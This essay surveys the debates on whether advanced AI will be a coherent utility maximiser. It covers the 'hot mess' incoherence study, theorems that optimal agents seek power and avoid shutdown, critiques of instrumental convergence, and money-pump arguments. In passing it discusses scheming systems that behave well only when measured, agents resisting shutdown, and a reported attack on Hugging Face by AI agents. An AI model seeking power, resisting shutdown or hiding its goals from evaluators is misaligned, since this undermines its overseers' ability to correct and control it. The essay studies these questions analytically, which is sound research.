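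Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on every kind of task. Questions that need more reasoning are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence, though accuracy was similar. They found the same pattern in the software repairs when they compared attempts by number of actions.

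Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more. The researchers collected 320 answers to each scientific question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same. But an agent acting in the world often can't return to the same state and try again, so it can't always average over several attempts.

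As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Larger models had lower bias and variance, but on hard questions bias fell faster than variance. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They think this suggests that the networks learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably over many steps. Each network always picked its most likely next step, so the variance came from differences between starting points, not from random choices from the same starting point.

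Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to be inconsistent and serve no stable goal, like industrial accidents. But their tasks had correct answers or tests, and they thought training hadn't rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that bias would dominate, because other errors would shrink as systems improved while the mistake in the reward remained. We therefore learn little from the study about how often training will produce a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

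### Objections to the study

RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) argues that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with what people usually mean by the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1 even though it hardly ever made a mistake, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would score 0.

The software tests show why this happens. Suppose a model's code passes a test in 20 per cent of runs. The error is 0.8, bias² is 0.8² = 0.64 and variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.16/0.8 = 0.2. If a better model passes in 80 per cent of runs, the variance is still 0.16 but the error is only 0.2. Error-incoherence therefore rises to 0.8. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. For a set of equally weighted tests, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would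 have been a pass on another run.

A larger model can therefore have higher error-incoherence just because it no longer fails the same questions every time. RobertM also points out that for Gemma 3, another family of models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The finding about length is harder to attribute to higher accuracy, because accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning and similar for longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

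*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that error-incoherence rises with reasoning length but questions the explanation. A short argument may make only one wrong answer to a question look plausible, while longer arguments could support three. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of which model answered it. Models may also reason for longer on runs where they are already undecided.

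Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, which moves from one state to the next as it produces text, and almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed quantity. RobertM quotes the language model Claude Opus 4.5 replying that almost none of them produce grammatical English either. The reply is a good one, because developers don't pick systems at random. They train language models to write grammatically and also to complete long tasks.

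In reply to RobertM, the research team agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results implied for alignment. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and said they hadn't studied whether a model's errors within a single run are consistent with each other.

### Error-incoherence and the utility axioms

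An agent can violate the axioms without any error-incoherence. The fruit agent always takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. If the correct choice is the fruit with the higher reward, the agent's only mistake is taking the cherry over the apple. It makes this mistake every time, so its error-incoherence is 0 even though its preferences are circular.

An agent can also have high error-incoherence without violating the axioms. Suppose a model's utility depends only on answering correctly, and it assigns two answers the same probability of being right. It is indifferent between them, so it may pick one at random on each run. If one of them is correct, the model will be wrong half the time, and its error-incoherence will be about 0.5. A commenter on RobertM's post makes a similar point about games such as rock paper scissors, where the best strategy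 is to play unpredictably.

Variation in a model's answers counts against utility maximisation if the model strictly prefers one answer and its beliefs stay the same. But a model writes a new chain of reasoning on each run. The reasoning may cover different considerations and lead to a different belief, and the model's choice may be sensible given that belief. To test the axioms, an experimenter would have to check whether choices between several outcomes are consistent with one another, either within one run or across runs with the same beliefs.

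Another commenter defended the study's relevance to AI risk, arguing that a competent system with a wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, because it can achieve that goal. In one case of goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a platform game learned to run to the right instead of finding a coin. Failures that vary a lot are therefore some evidence against a stable wrong goal. RobertM replied that a scheming system might behave well whenever people were measuring it, so the measurements wouldn't reveal its goal.

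### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents shows only that agents can be goal-directed, although some writers cite it as evidence that training makes them coherent. An agent with one strong aim can sustain an attack even if it has circular preferences among everything it cares less about. Any of a reward-seeker, a schemer or a kludge with a habit of beating tests could have taken part. A better test of coherence would be to find several results that the agents will work for, make them choose between each pair, and see whether their choices fit a ranking.

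## Whether most utility functions lead to seeking power

Most of the predictions so far have needed a guess about what the agent values. Another way to make utility maximisation testable is to ask which actions would serve most goals. If nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on, we could predict that it will resist shutdown even if we don't know its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this idea *instrumental convergence*. He thinks that certain means, such as survival and resources, would help with a wide range of goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

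### The theorem and its symmetry

Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Suppose an agent has to go left or right. Left leads to a dead end, where it stays permanently. Right leads to a junction, where it can choose one of three rooms and stay there. The agent cares only about where it ends up. We know nothing else about its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four final states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Going left is optimal only if the dead end is the best of the four, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms, the probability would be 99/100.

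The argument doesn't really depend on random draws. Suppose the dead end on the left is worth 10 and the three rooms on the right are worth 5, 3 and 0, so the agent should go left. If we swap the 10 with the reward of any one room, the agent should go right. Swapping in this way turns every reward function that favours left into three that favour right, one for each room, and no two left-favouring functions produce the same result. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states, 6 favour left and 18 favour right.

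Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states turns the second set into part of the first. Under further conditions on which states the agent can reach, at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. When they say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they count every permutation equally and include ties.

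They also define the *power* of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible rewards:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can't change it, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

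In some environments, seeking power in this sense is suboptimal for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a state with a power of 3/4 and one with a power of 2/3. Going to the state with more power is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

The theorem applies to shutdown because researchers often model it as a state that the agent can never leave, like the dead end. In Pac-Man, an agent that runs into a ghost is stuck with "game over", while one that survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost if the agent maximises its long-run average reward, even though few of them resemble the game's real score. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their proofs assume optimal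 policies and a finite environment that the agent can fully observe.

### Three buttons that do nothing

Now suppose the dead end contains three buttons, and the agent has to press one of them, but pressing it does nothing. If the agent's utility depends only on where it ends up, going right is still optimal with probability 3/4.

But suppose its utility can depend on the whole history of its actions, as in Shah's construction, and we draw a utility for each history independently. Going left can lead to three histories, one for each button, and going right can lead to three, one for each room. The best of the six is equally likely to be on either side, so the probability that going right is optimal falls to 1/2. With nine buttons it would fall to 3/12 = 1/4, and going to the dead end would be optimal for most utility functions.

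The agent maximises its utility perfectly in all of these cases, so maximisation alone doesn't produce the 3/4. We also have to assume that the agent may care which room it is in but doesn't care which button it presses. The same question of what may count as an outcome arose for states and histories.

The choice of outcomes can also strengthen the tendency. Suppose a robot can either visit one of three rooms on each of five days or lock itself in a dark cupboard for good. In the cupboard, it can still issue one of three commands a day, but the commands have no effect.

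| What utility depends on | Outcomes outside | Outcomes in the cupboard | Chance that staying out is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the robot is on the last day | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Everything it sees over the five days | 243 | 1 | 99.6% |
| Every choice and command it makes | 243 | 243 | 50% |

### Agents that don't maximise

The theorem assumed that agents act optimally, which trained systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced this assumption with a weaker one. The paper covers any method of making decisions that depends on a parameter, such as a utility function or the reward in training. Such a method is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if permuting the parameter can turn any setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n different permutations each do this for every setting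 that favours A, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many permutations of any setting favour B as favour A. The proof works by counting partners, as in the example of the four final states, where n is 3.

The result covers agents that don't maximise anything. An agent that always picks the final state with the lowest reward also goes right for 18 of the 24 assignments. An agent that ignores its rewards and heads for a final state at random goes right three quarters of the time. The result doesn't cover an agent that goes left whatever its parameter is. So if we see agents tend to go right, we learn something about them, but not that they maximise utility.

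For learned agents, the parameter is usually the training reward, and retargetability is a property of the training process. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so rewarding it for treasure elsewhere makes no difference. A better algorithm might find the key in the first room, then explore three more rooms and find a sword. If the key is worth more than the sword, the trained agent may stay in the first room. If we swap their values, it will leave to get the sword.

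Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, because people want algorithms that can teach many different tasks. They speculate that sufficiently advanced training will therefore produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward. Someone could test the simple version by training 24 agents, one for each assignment of the four rewards. If training reliably teaches each agent to reach its best final state, 18 of them should go right. One agent's choice could not refute this prediction, because it is about the whole group.

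In the paper's discussion of the game's first move, whether most reward functions favour going down again depends on which outcomes they reward. The player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If the reward is for the first move itself, four times as many permutations favour one of the other moves as favour going down. But if the reward is for what happens later, and the player will die unless it goes down, most reward functions favour going down.

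### Goals that nobody drew at random

One objection is that developers don't choose goals at random. Suppose they want a robot to shut down when asked, so they assign 10 to the dead end and 0 to each room. Three of the four ways to place the 10 would send the robot to a room, but the developers chose the fourth. Turner and colleagues recognise that developers usually try to specify a good reward, which makes some permutations more likely than others. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

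Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can learn little about any actual agent from permutations of its values. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, and in 18 of them a crime gets the highest value. It doesn't follow that this person was lucky to turn out decent, or that adding more crimes to the list would make them more dangerous. Their upbringing strongly influenced their values, and training may have a similar effect on an AI system's values.

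This is a strong objection to inferring an agent's behaviour from a count of permutations, and weighting goals by simplicity would only replace one assumption about training with another. But the objection doesn't show that training will produce the right goals. Thorstad thinks that the known cases of misgeneralised goals mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand morality well enough to avoid gross mistakes. In support, he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused, but this is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do, since Zhou and Ackerman found that language models' stated preferences had little effect on how well they worked.

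Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and most reward functions favour going there. We could accept this conclusion, but then we could easily avoid the danger by building a Dreamland. Or we could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all of Dreamland's states are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument, which treated shutdown as unattractive because it was only one state.

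Dreamland works like the dead end with nine buttons. A defender might reasonably reply that a robot which cares about delivering parcels would avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, since it can't deliver anything from either. But this prediction depends on a guess about what the robot values, which the counting argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Random desires without the usual conclusions

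In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires, and asks what she is likely to choose. He sets aside the worry that training Sia for a task would make her more likely to want to do it. Even so, he doesn't find a general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. If Sia only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources will delay the milk.

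Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent has three options. One leads to a known result, and each of the others is a 50-50 gamble between two other results. We draw the agent's utility for each of the five results from the same bell curve. The certain option is then best about 36.6 per cent of the time, and each gamble about 31.7 per cent. Each gamble is best less often because its expected utility is an average of two utilities, which is less likely to be extremely high or low.

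There is also a bias towards options that give an agent more choices later. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' example, where the agent could choose its room after going right. With a symmetric distribution of rewards, going right would have been optimal only half the time if it had led to one of the three rooms at random.

Gallow warns that having more choices later isn't the same as surviving or gaining power, though these may coincide in some decisions. Sia's desires are about complete ways the world could be, and two of these may differ only in which button she presses. The dead end with nine buttons therefore gives her more choices than the junction with three rooms, but few people would say it gives her more power.

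The remaining bias is towards keeping her current desires, as Bostrom expected. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the reasoning behind this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that superintelligence is likely to end in catastrophe, and that finding out how dangerous superintelligence is will take careful empirical work.

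### Having power and pursuing it

Gallow and Thorstad both object to the step from "power would be useful" to "the agent will pursue it". Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but won't try to earn it, because it would take too much time. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Costs like these can remove the tendency in the original example. Suppose final states are worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and reaching the junction costs c. If c is between 0 and 1, the probability that going right is optimal is

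3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

At a cost of 0.25, this is almost exactly 1/2. Gallow points out that we can't assume the cost is small for a very capable agent, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want, and we have said nothing about what it wants. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related difficulty that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal.

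*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to instrumental convergence. It accepts that in many situations, no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the idea doesn't help us predict what the agent will do. But it argues that the idea is more likely to help if future agents have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

A small change to the example shows why this might be so. As it stands, the agent can't reach the dead end by going right, so some goals favour going left and others favour going right. Suppose we add a door from the junction to the dead end. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, and not about the longer route, going right is now at least as good as going left under every utility function. We no longer need to count goals or assume they were drawn at random. An agent with near-absolute power would be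 in a similar position, because it could bring about almost anything it could have brought about without that power. But an agent that also cares about how it gains power, for example because it is unwilling to take control away from people, may still turn the opportunity down.

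## Whether violating the axioms costs an agent anything

Most of the arguments about power concern agents whose preferences already obey the axioms. The usual reason to expect this of advanced AI is that if an agent's preferences violate the axioms, someone can supposedly lead it, through trades it finds acceptable, into a loss it could have avoided. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. Some use money pumps to argue that the axioms are requirements of rationality, and others use them to predict that capable systems will come to obey the axioms. A money pump might support one of these claims without supporting the other.

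### A dean with three contracts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with an academic in 1955 who could have any of three jobs:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title.

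She starts with contract A. The dean hints that C might be available, and she pays him $20 to swap A for C. She pays another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

The pump works only if the dean knows her preferences and offers these trades in this order. Contract A must also be the same outcome at the end as it was at the start. And she has to treat each offer as if it were the last choice she would make. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to this assumption, since an agent could look at the whole series of offers before accepting any.

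Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard money pump. An agent who knows what offers are coming can reason backwards from the last one. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending up with A and $60 less. She would rather have C and be only $20 down, so she would refuse the second offer. The first offer therefore gets her C for $20. She prefers that to keeping A, so she accepts, and pays only once for a job she wanted and couldn't have had for free.

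### A pump that works against foresight

The dean can still exploit her by asking for the money first:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A, and the negotiation ends.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge, and the negotiation ends.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no charge. If she refuses this too, she keeps A and pays nothing.

At the third step, she would take C over A. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So the first step is a choice between B and A with $20 less, and she pays the $20 to keep A. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she can foresee that she wouldn't refuse the third.

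Gustafsson favours this version because it doesn't assume that she would still trust her own judgement after making an irrational choice. He also adds more offers until she pays over $1,000,000. The extended version requires her preferences to stay the same when every option improves by the same small sum, such as a penny.

She could escape by sticking to a resolution to refuse everything, but she would then have to turn down C at the third step even though she prefers it to A. Gustafsson rules this out with a principle he calls *decision-tree separability*, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open to the agent. Much of the dispute about money pumps concerns this principle.

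The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended a rule that would also save her. Under this rule, she avoids, where she can, any option that might lead to a result she wouldn't have picked from the full list. She would never pick A with $20 less from a list that included A, so she refuses to pay. Ahmed points out that she avoids exploitation even if following the rule is irrational. Gustafsson replies that this is irrelevant to whether circular preferences are rational, and he constructs a more complicated money pump to exploit agents who follow the rule. But Ahmed's point is highly relevant to predicting AI, because if a system avoids the loss, the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences, even if its way of avoiding the loss is irrational.

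### Preferences with gaps

Besides having circular preferences, an agent can violate the axioms by having no ranking of some pair of options, which violates Completeness. AI researchers have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that no such theorem exists.

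He argues that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent will incur losses if its preferences violate the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's connect axioms to a utility function, but neither involves losses. Dutch book arguments show that if an agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, someone can sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but these arguments restrict only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps do connect the axioms with losses, but they are arguments with disputable assumptions, not theorems.

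One commenter thought Thornley was attacking an extreme view that hardly anyone holds, that we can represent every sufficiently advanced AI system as maximising expected utility. Thornley replied that he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility would follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

His counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences. She owns a Fabergé egg (A) and has lost her wedding album (B). She can't rank the two, and adding or subtracting a dollar doesn't change that. She prefers A to the egg with a dollar less (A−), but she ranks B neither above nor below either of them.

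A trader offers her the album for the egg, then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. She can accept either trade without going against her preferences. If she accepts both, she ends up with the egg and a dollar less (A−), when she could have kept A. Someone exactly indifferent between the egg and the album would refuse the second trade, because she would prefer the album to the egg with a dollar less.

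Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Once she has given up A, she refuses A− and keeps the album. She isn't acting against her preferences, because she never preferred A− to the album.

The policy also won't force her to take the worse of two options later on, provided she knows which trades are coming and can work backwards from them. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and she prefers B to C. The policy could force her to take C only if B were worse than A. C would then be worse than A too, because her strict preferences are transitive. But if she had known that both options were worse than A, she wouldn't have turned A down.

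Thornley limits the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option. Without this limit, suppose she turns down $10 for a 90 per cent chance of $100 and wins nothing. If someone then offered her $9, the policy would require her to refuse it because she had already turned down $10.

Sometimes she also has to look ahead. Suppose the trader offers to swap her egg for the album, then to swap the album for the egg and a dollar. If she keeps the egg, she misses a free dollar, and Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments that this is also a dominated strategy. She can avoid both traps by choosing a plan whose result is no worse than any other available plan's, then sticking to it. As she carries it out, she loses options but gains no new ones, so she never reaches a point where she would prefer something else.

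### Whether the policy is completeness in disguise

Gustafsson has a stronger money pump for incomplete preferences, which Thornley also discusses. By separability, trading B for A− can't be irrational just because A was once available. But trading A for B and then B for A− is irrational, so the mistake must have been the first trade. Gustafsson infers that an agent should keep A if giving it up leads to a choice between A− and B. He then uses this rule to build a pump in which the agent's preferences force it into a loss.

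To predict what an AI system will do, we would need a different version of separability, namely that advanced agents' choices don't in fact depend on options that are no longer available. Thornley's policy is a counterexample, and an agent has an obvious motive to adopt it. So even if Gustafsson is right about what rationality requires, it doesn't follow that advanced agents will have complete preferences.

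Another reply is that an agent following the policy will behave as if it has complete preferences. If it once chose A over B, it will never choose a slightly worse version of B over A, so it behaves as if it had ranked them. As it makes more choices, it will treat more options as ranked in this way. Thornley accepts that after a sufficiently wide variety of choices, the agent must act as if its preferences were complete. But this could take a very long time, or never happen, and until then many gaps may remain. For example, an agent that has chosen A over B may still be unable to rank A against a slightly better version of B.

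We can detect the difference if we describe outcomes coarsely. The owner of the egg might take either the egg or the album when she first has to choose between them, so a utility function must give A and B the same value. The same is true of A− and B. But then

u(A) = u(B) = u(A−),

although she prefers A to A−. No utility function fits, even though the trader can't make her lose a dollar. We could find one that does by treating "the egg with a dollar less, after turning down the egg" as a separate outcome. This is the move that made Maurice's holiday preferences consistent, and it would save the claim at the cost of its content.

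Yudkowsky was not persuaded by Thornley's argument, which he compared to saying that the theorems don't apply to a rock because it has no preferences. He asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but doesn't follow dominated strategies. Thornley replied that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. He added that his agent does prefer some things to others and can be arbitrarily powerful. The exchange didn't settle whether training is likely to produce such an agent.

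### Trades that come as a surprise

Thornley's defence is weaker if the agent doesn't know what it will be offered. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but can't rank A and C. It might choose C over A, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It has then paid two pennies for A, which it could have chosen for free at the start.

If the agent knows about the later trades, it will avoid this by choosing A. But a commenter noticed that it would also pay a penny for A at the start, because choosing C would eventually cost it two. If there were no later trades, it might choose C, even with A available for free. So the agent seems to be paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but he pointed out that the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had.

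He also conceded that we may not be entitled to assume an AI system knows in advance which trades it will face. Without this assumption, the pump seems to work, so we may have some reason to expect advanced agents to have transitive preferences. He added that Adam Bales was then writing a paper that discussed considerations on the other side. Surprises can hurt agents with complete preferences too. An agent might turn down A because it expects something better, and then find that only worse versions of A are left.

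An agent must also remember what it turned down to follow Thornley's policy. Another commenter argued that remembering past choices takes resources that the agent might do better to use for something else. If so, developing a complete ranking could be a less resource-intensive way to avoid losses.

### Theorems that start from efficiency

Some defenders of utility maximisation prefer to start from efficiency rather than from trades with an exploiter. Suppose a street trader has to decide what to sell tomorrow, and her profits will depend on the weather:

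| Stock | Profit if it rains | Profit if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | £60 | £10 |
| A mixture | £40 | £40 |
| Ice cream | £10 | £60 |
| Newspapers | £30 | £30 |

Newspapers are a dominated choice, because the mixture earns more whatever the weather. Umbrellas maximise expected profit if the probability of rain is above 60 per cent, ice cream does if it is below 40 per cent, and the mixture does in between. So if she avoids dominated choices, she acts as if she assigned a probability to rain and maximised her expected profit. The complete class theorem generalises this connection.

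The argument doesn't need an exploiter, and it rules out some behaviour because it assumes from the start that the trader shouldn't waste profit. But measuring results by profit also puts them all on a single scale. If the trader also cares about her free time and has no settled view of how much profit an hour is worth, her preferences are incomplete and the theorem doesn't apply.

For learned agents, the training score can take the place of profit, since it is a single number even if the system's own preferences are incomplete. The selection argument therefore has a better basis in efficiency than in money pumps. It gives us some reason to expect that a heavily trained system won't waste whatever its score measured, but much less reason to expect that it will have a complete ranking of everything else.

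### Why an incoherent agent should mind

More basically, Grace asks why the academic should conclude that the trades were a mistake rather than that losing $60 was fine. Losing money is bad for an agent only if it prefers having more money. The academic does, but she also thought every trade with the dean was worth its price.

Grace sharpens the problem with the example of someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. This person would pay $2 for an apple and then sell it for $1. By those comparisons, $1 is as good as $2, and repeating the trades makes any sum as good as any other. If everything is equally good, becoming more consistent is no improvement. Grace notes that people seem to become more consistent over time, but she wanted an argument that also applies to unfamiliar kinds of mind.

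Gustafsson discusses a rule that gives a partial answer for circular preferences. The academic has no best contract to choose, because each is worse than one of the others. Under the rule, she should reject an option if another one beats it and also beats everything it beats. Contract A with $20 less is worse than A, and the only contract it beats is B, which A also beats, so she should reject it. She needn't reject A, B or C. C beats A, for example, but A beats B and C doesn't. So even by her own circular preferences, paying for a contract she could have kept for free is especially wrong.

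This gives her a reason to avoid the pump, but it doesn't determine which preference she should give up. It also gives no reason to an agent that doesn't care about what it loses. Gustafsson himself says that money has no special connection with rationality, and that freely losing it isn't irrational for someone who doesn't prefer having more.

Training or competition may still remove the waste, as in the selection argument, whether or not the agent minds.

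### Whether obeying the axioms prevents losses

Even if violating the axioms always led to losses, obeying them might not prevent losses. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a post from April 2026, argues that an agent can obey all of Savage's axioms and still be indifferent between two acts, one of which is better in every state of the world.

The argument holds when the states form an infinite list and every set of states counts as an event. Savage's axioms then imply that each individual state has probability 0. For example, if a whole number from 1 upwards is drawn with every number equally likely, no number can have a probability above 0, because enough of them together would then have a probability above 1. One ticket pays nothing, and another pays £1/n if the number is n, so it pays £1 for 1 and 50p for 2.

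The second ticket pays more whichever number is drawn. But the probability of drawing one of the first thousand numbers is 0, and for every later number the ticket pays less than a tenth of a penny, so its expected value is below a tenth of a penny. The same reasoning with the first million numbers shows that its expected value is below a ten-thousandth of a penny. Since we can repeat this with ever larger numbers, its expected value must be 0. An agent whose utility is proportional to money is therefore indifferent between the two tickets.

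Stinchcombe (1994), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, had already traced this kind of paradox to the fact that Savage's probabilities needn't be *countably additive*, which means that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events needn't add up to the probability that one of them occurs. The paper mentions that this can also lead to money pumps. For larger infinities of states, the 2026 argument needs an additional axiom of set theory.

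*Savage Without Monotonicity* notes that its example can't be constructed if we require countable additivity, add an explicit axiom that agents prefer acts that dominate others, or suitably restrict the states or outcomes. The example shows that Savage's axioms alone don't rule out dominated choices. It needs infinitely many states and ever smaller prizes, so it isn't evidence that a real AI system would choose a dominated option.

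### What the pumps require and what they predict

As an argument about rationality, the pump against circular preferences is fairly strong. It works against agents with foresight, and the result is bad by the academic's own preferences. But it depends on separability, and on treating A as the same outcome whether or not she had to pay to keep it. She might say that she doesn't generally mind having A with $20 less, but dislikes paying for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson replies that we should treat two outcomes as the same if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. Like Broome's rule about justifiers, this limits what a rational agent may care about.

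The case for requiring Completeness is weaker, because the owner of the egg can avoid every loss without ranking the egg and the album. This matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all rely on Completeness. He also describes the argument for Continuity as not quite a money-pump argument.

To predict a system's behaviour, we also need to know that the trades will come up and that the losses matter to the system or to whatever shapes it. Even then, a system could stop losing money by remembering what it turned down, refusing certain trades, or adopting a complete ranking. Only the last of these would make it an expected utility maximiser over the original outcomes. Training can reduce some failures of rationality, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes in its discussion of language models, but that doesn't show which of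 these solutions training would favour.

The answer matters for Thornley's proposal to train AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that they will let people shut them down. If avoiding exploitation required complete preferences, a capable system might be under pressure to make its preferences complete. If a policy like his is enough to avoid exploitation, the system could keep its preferences incomplete without wasting anything.

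Experimenters could test for such a policy by varying only what a system has already turned down. They would first find options that it treats like the egg and the album, then offer it a choice between A− and B, sometimes at the start and sometimes after it has given up A for B. A system that follows Thornley's policy may take A− in the first case but never in the second, whereas a system that maximises a utility function over these three options has no reason to choose differently.
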